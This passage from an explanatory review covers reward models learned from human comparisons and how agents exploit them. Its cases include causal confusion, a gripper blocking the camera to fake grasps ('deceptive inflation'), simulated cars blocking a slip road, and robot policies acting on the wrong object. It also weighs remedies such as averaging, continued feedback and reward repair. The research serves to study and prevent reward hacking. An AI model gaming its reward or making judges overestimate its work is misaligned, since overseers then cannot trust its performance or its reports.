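The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster joint movement went with slightly higher rewards, and the reward model had learned this weak correlation. The agent spun the arm far faster than any arm in the recordings, which turned a small error in the model into a large reward. The learned reward totalled 45.0 for the spinning arm and only 3.4 for an arm trained on the true reward, so the learning algorithm had successfully optimised a faulty reward.

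Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the model rewards something that accompanies good behaviour instead of what makes it good. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, from the reaching model's input improved the agent a lot. It didn't help with feeding, where the confusion involved the spoon's position, which the model needed. Feeding success rose from 5.7 percent with 780 comparisons to 60.3 percent with the full set, but more comparisons hardly helped with scratching.

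A model can also fail because it lacks a measurement that the judge used. When the researchers hid the food from the feeding model, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. An agent that couldn't see the food but trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 percent of the time. The task was therefore possible without seeing the food, but the reward model couldn't learn what the judge cared about. (The 97.3 percent for full information is well above the 60.3 percent in the main test, so the feeding results evidently vary a good deal between set-ups.)

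Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. When the answers were noisy, an agent trained on a reward model with 99.5 percent accuracy did worse than one trained on a model with 98.5 percent. The held-out pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs, so they couldn't reveal errors about behaviour that only a trained agent would produce. But all of this evidence comes from scripted comparisons of whole recordings that the researchers had collected in advance, whereas the 2017 method gathers new clips as the agent changes.

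### Training a second agent on a finished reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* gathered comparisons during training, then froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, the researchers varied how much the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Original agents that practised more, up to 8 million steps in total, ran better, but new agents trained on their reward models performed worse than those trained on the reward models of agents with only 1 million steps.

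This is probably because an agent that improves quickly produces mostly clips of good running. The reward model then gets little data on the transition from bad to good, which is where a new agent has to start. The usual test is therefore misleading, because the agent that looked better had the less useful reward. The result comes from ten reward models for each amount of practice, with five new agents trained on each.

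In a smaller experiment, an agent moved around a grid with two rooms joined by a doorway and earned reward for staying in the inner room. Because this original agent seldom left that room, the reward model had few clips of the outer one, and a single network sometimes gave squares there very high rewards by accident. Some new agents pursued these "reward delusions" and earned almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

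Averaging works because separate networks tend to make different accidental errors. Suppose the inner room is worth 1 per step, and five networks give one outer square rewards of 3, 0.5, 0, 0 and −1. An agent trained on the first network goes to that square, but the average is only 0.5, so an agent trained on the average stays inside. Averaging would probably not have helped the feeding robot, because all five networks would have learned from recordings in which the spoon came from the front.

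The learned reward matters to anyone who hopes to reuse it with a better algorithm or a new robot, but someone who only wants a robot that works in one place can keep the original agent and discard the reward model. The paper argues that if a reward can't train a new agent, the method has really learned a policy, with the reward as a temporary aid. Its experiments used simple tasks and scripted answers, and the effect of extra practice didn't appear in the grid world.

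### Judges who see only part of the scene

The gripper raises a problem that more data cannot solve. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person who sees part of the scene forms a belief about the rest, then compares clips by the return they expect given that belief. An algorithm that treats these comparisons as if the person had seen everything trains the agent to look as good as possible.

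The paper's examples involve a software assistant that can hide error messages, but the reasoning also applies to the gripper. Suppose a real grasp is worth 10, a failed one is worth 0, and an attempt in full view succeeds 60 percent of the time. Such attempts are worth 6 on average, and the viewer values them correctly. If the robot instead blocks the view with its hand and grasps nothing, a viewer who thinks there is a 70 percent chance of a hidden grasp values the clip at 7, so the robot learns to block the view. If the viewer puts that chance below 60 percent, the robot learns to grasp.

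Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better because it makes the judge overestimate it. A judge who is too suspicious causes the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real performance to avoid being underestimated. For example, a robot might always grasp successfully behind an obstacle, while the viewer gives it only a 50 percent chance, so a grasp worth 10 appears to be worth 5. If the robot can hold the object up to the camera for a penalty of 3, it will do so every time, because its apparent reward rises from 5 to 7 even though its true reward falls from 10 to 7.

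They prove that the best-looking policy must have at least one of these faults if it isn't truly the best and the truly best policy doesn't look the best. The proof assumes that a given state always looks the same to the judge. They don't estimate how common such cases are.

An algorithm that knows what the judge can see and believes may do better. In four toy problems where the standard method failed, allowing for the judge's limited view led to the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. The judge still gives the same answer for two states that look identical. If a viewer thinks a blocked view has a 70% chance of hiding a real grasp, a value of 7 for that view fits a real grasp worth 10 and a fake one worth 0. It also fits a real grasp worth 4 and a fake one worth 14, since $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 14 = 7$. Unless clearer clips establish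 one of these values, even unlimited comparisons can't rule out a reward that favours faking.

### Repairing loopholes while the agent trains

The 2018 researchers were encouraged that they saw lasting exploitation only when they had stopped the feedback and frozen the learned reward. If comparisons continue, people see the agent's new trick in the clips and reject it, and the updated model stops rewarding it. With continued feedback, the score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the answers contained mistakes. The 2017 Pong result also suggests that continued feedback prevents lasting exploitation.

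New comparisons correct the learned reward quickly once a trick is common, but slowly while it is rare. After the first 500 comparisons, the 2018 agents got about 13 new ones per 100,000 steps on average. If a trick takes up 1 percent of the agent's play, about 2 percent of randomly chosen pairs include it, so a judge sees it roughly once every 400,000 steps. If it takes up half of the play, three quarters of the pairs include it. An agent in a simulator can do the wrong thing for a few hundred thousand steps without harm, but a physical robot could damage itself or its surroundings in far fewer.

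The person must also notice the fault. The frozen-reward comparison seems to have used scripted teachers, because the researchers chose the best of several runs and had only one run per human result. A script that reads the game's score can't overlook a loophole. The people who judged the gripper did overlook one and kept rewarding it. Contractors in the 2018 study also kept rewarding fruitless movements that looked like promising exploration.

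Continuing feedback may not correct a learned reward, even when the judge never misses a fault. In a preliminary test, Tien's team retrained the reward model and the agent together for 50 rounds. Each round added ten recordings of the latest agent, which a script compared with one another and with the original recordings. The model's test error stayed very low, but the agent still behaved badly. Each round only briefly adjusted a model that had already learned the wrong cue, so starting from scratch might have worked better. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that continuing feedback reliably fixes the problem.

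### Other remedies

OpenAI dealt with the gripper by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. This is easy to do and treats the cause, but somebody had to recognise the trick first. OpenAI says it addressed "this particular problem" and doesn't report how well people judged other grasps.

Another approach is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people have judged. Tien's team trained a network to tell recorded behaviour from the agent's, and subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the two diverged. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. The agent exploited errors in the penalty network as well, and behaved worse. They didn't update that network during training, and doing so might work better. A penalty for disagreement among several reward models would have the same weakness as averaging them, since it can't detect an error that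 they all share.

Attaching reasons to choices is meant to address causal confusion, and it did make reward models more accurate when researchers swapped the colours of the cubes. Accuracy was not very informative in Tien's experiments, so a better test would be how an agent behaves after long training on such a reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use comparisons to repair a written reward instead of replacing it. One of their tasks is to control self-driving cars on a simulated motorway. The written reward is the average speed of traffic, and the cars learn to block a slip road so that nobody can join. The repair works in a loop:

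1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Compare recordings of this agent with recordings of a reference policy, which needn't be good.
3. Learn a correction $g$ from the answers, so that the new reward is $r_{\text{written}} + g$.
4. Repeat with the new reward.

The method limits the correction $g$ in two ways. Where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, training pushes $g$ towards zero. Where it doesn't, training favours lowering the rejected recording's reward over raising the preferred one's. Suppose blocking the road scores 10, ordinary driving scores 6, and the judge prefers ordinary driving. Either subtracting 5 from the first or adding 5 to the second would fix the order, but adding 5 would also reward the reference driver's bad habits. When the researchers removed these limits, the correction did reward those habits.

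Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the repair method on four tasks known for reward hacking: traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small gardening grid. With the same number of comparisons, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. The repaired rewards could also reliably train new agents. When the researchers trained agents for longer than they had during the repair, performance held up or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse on the insulin task.

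This is some of the best evidence that a learned correction can survive further training, though not indefinitely. Each method was run three times, and a script judged whole recordings by the true reward. A person doing the script's job would have to watch long simulations and notice, unprompted, that a slip road was blocked.

### Recent tests with machine judges on robots

The newest tests on robots mostly involve reward models that score camera images against a written instruction. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent to assemble a nut using only rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task, because the model often marked it as complete too early. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines another weakness, in which rewording the instruction changes the reward for the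 same recording.

A fault in a learned reward can be harder to spot when the agent is also improving. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training a robot policy against a reward model called Robometer raised its success rate at opening a drawer by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. The same effect appeared with a second reward model and on a physical robot. Such a reward model can pass both of the usual checks, which are that it scores successes above failures and that success rises during training.

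Suppose a robot succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, moves the wrong object in 10 percent and fumbles in 60 percent, and the reward model scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The average score is 0.39. Moving the wrong object scores 0.21 above average, so training makes both that error and success more common, and fumbling less common.

Designers can check for this before training because it depends on how the model scores the robot's existing failures. *CriticHack* also describes a repair that needs no human labels. A program redraws the images, putting back every object that the instruction doesn't name, then scores the attempt again, presumably so that moving the wrong object earns no reward. This removed the effect in both tasks tested and on the physical robot. The repair deals with one kind of error, which somebody had to identify first.

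An agent that practises in a learned simulator can also exploit the simulator's errors. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of two simulated routes to a goal, one of seven steps and one of three that passes through a wall. A person asked which is better may choose the shorter route and so reinforce the error. The method instead has people choose the more physically realistic clip and uses their answers to correct the simulator.

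### Putting finished rewards to the test

Almost all the experiments that measured these failures used scripts instead of people as judges, and few trained a new agent on the finished reward. A better test would have people teach agents several games and robot tasks, then freeze each reward model and give it to researchers who did not help make it. They would train new agents on it with several algorithms, for perhaps ten times as long as the original agent. The results would be measured by sensors whose readings the judges never saw, or by raters who had more camera angles and did not know the method. Other people would spend the same number of hours writing a reward for each task, or repairing a written one with comparisons, and those rewards would be tested the same way.

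If the new agents kept improving by the independent measure, the learned reward would be a sound target, at least for that amount of training. If they failed while agents with continuing feedback did well, a designer could not treat the reward as finished and would have to plan for supervision every time an agent trained.

The researchers could separately test the need for judges to notice faults by building a known loophole into each task, such as a spot where a gripper can hide an object from the main camera. They would give some judges one view and others several, then record how long the agent kept exploiting the loophole. If it stopped only when judges had several views, the remedy would be better cameras. If it continued even after judges had repeatedly rejected the behaviour, the problem would be in what the reward model could observe or learn.
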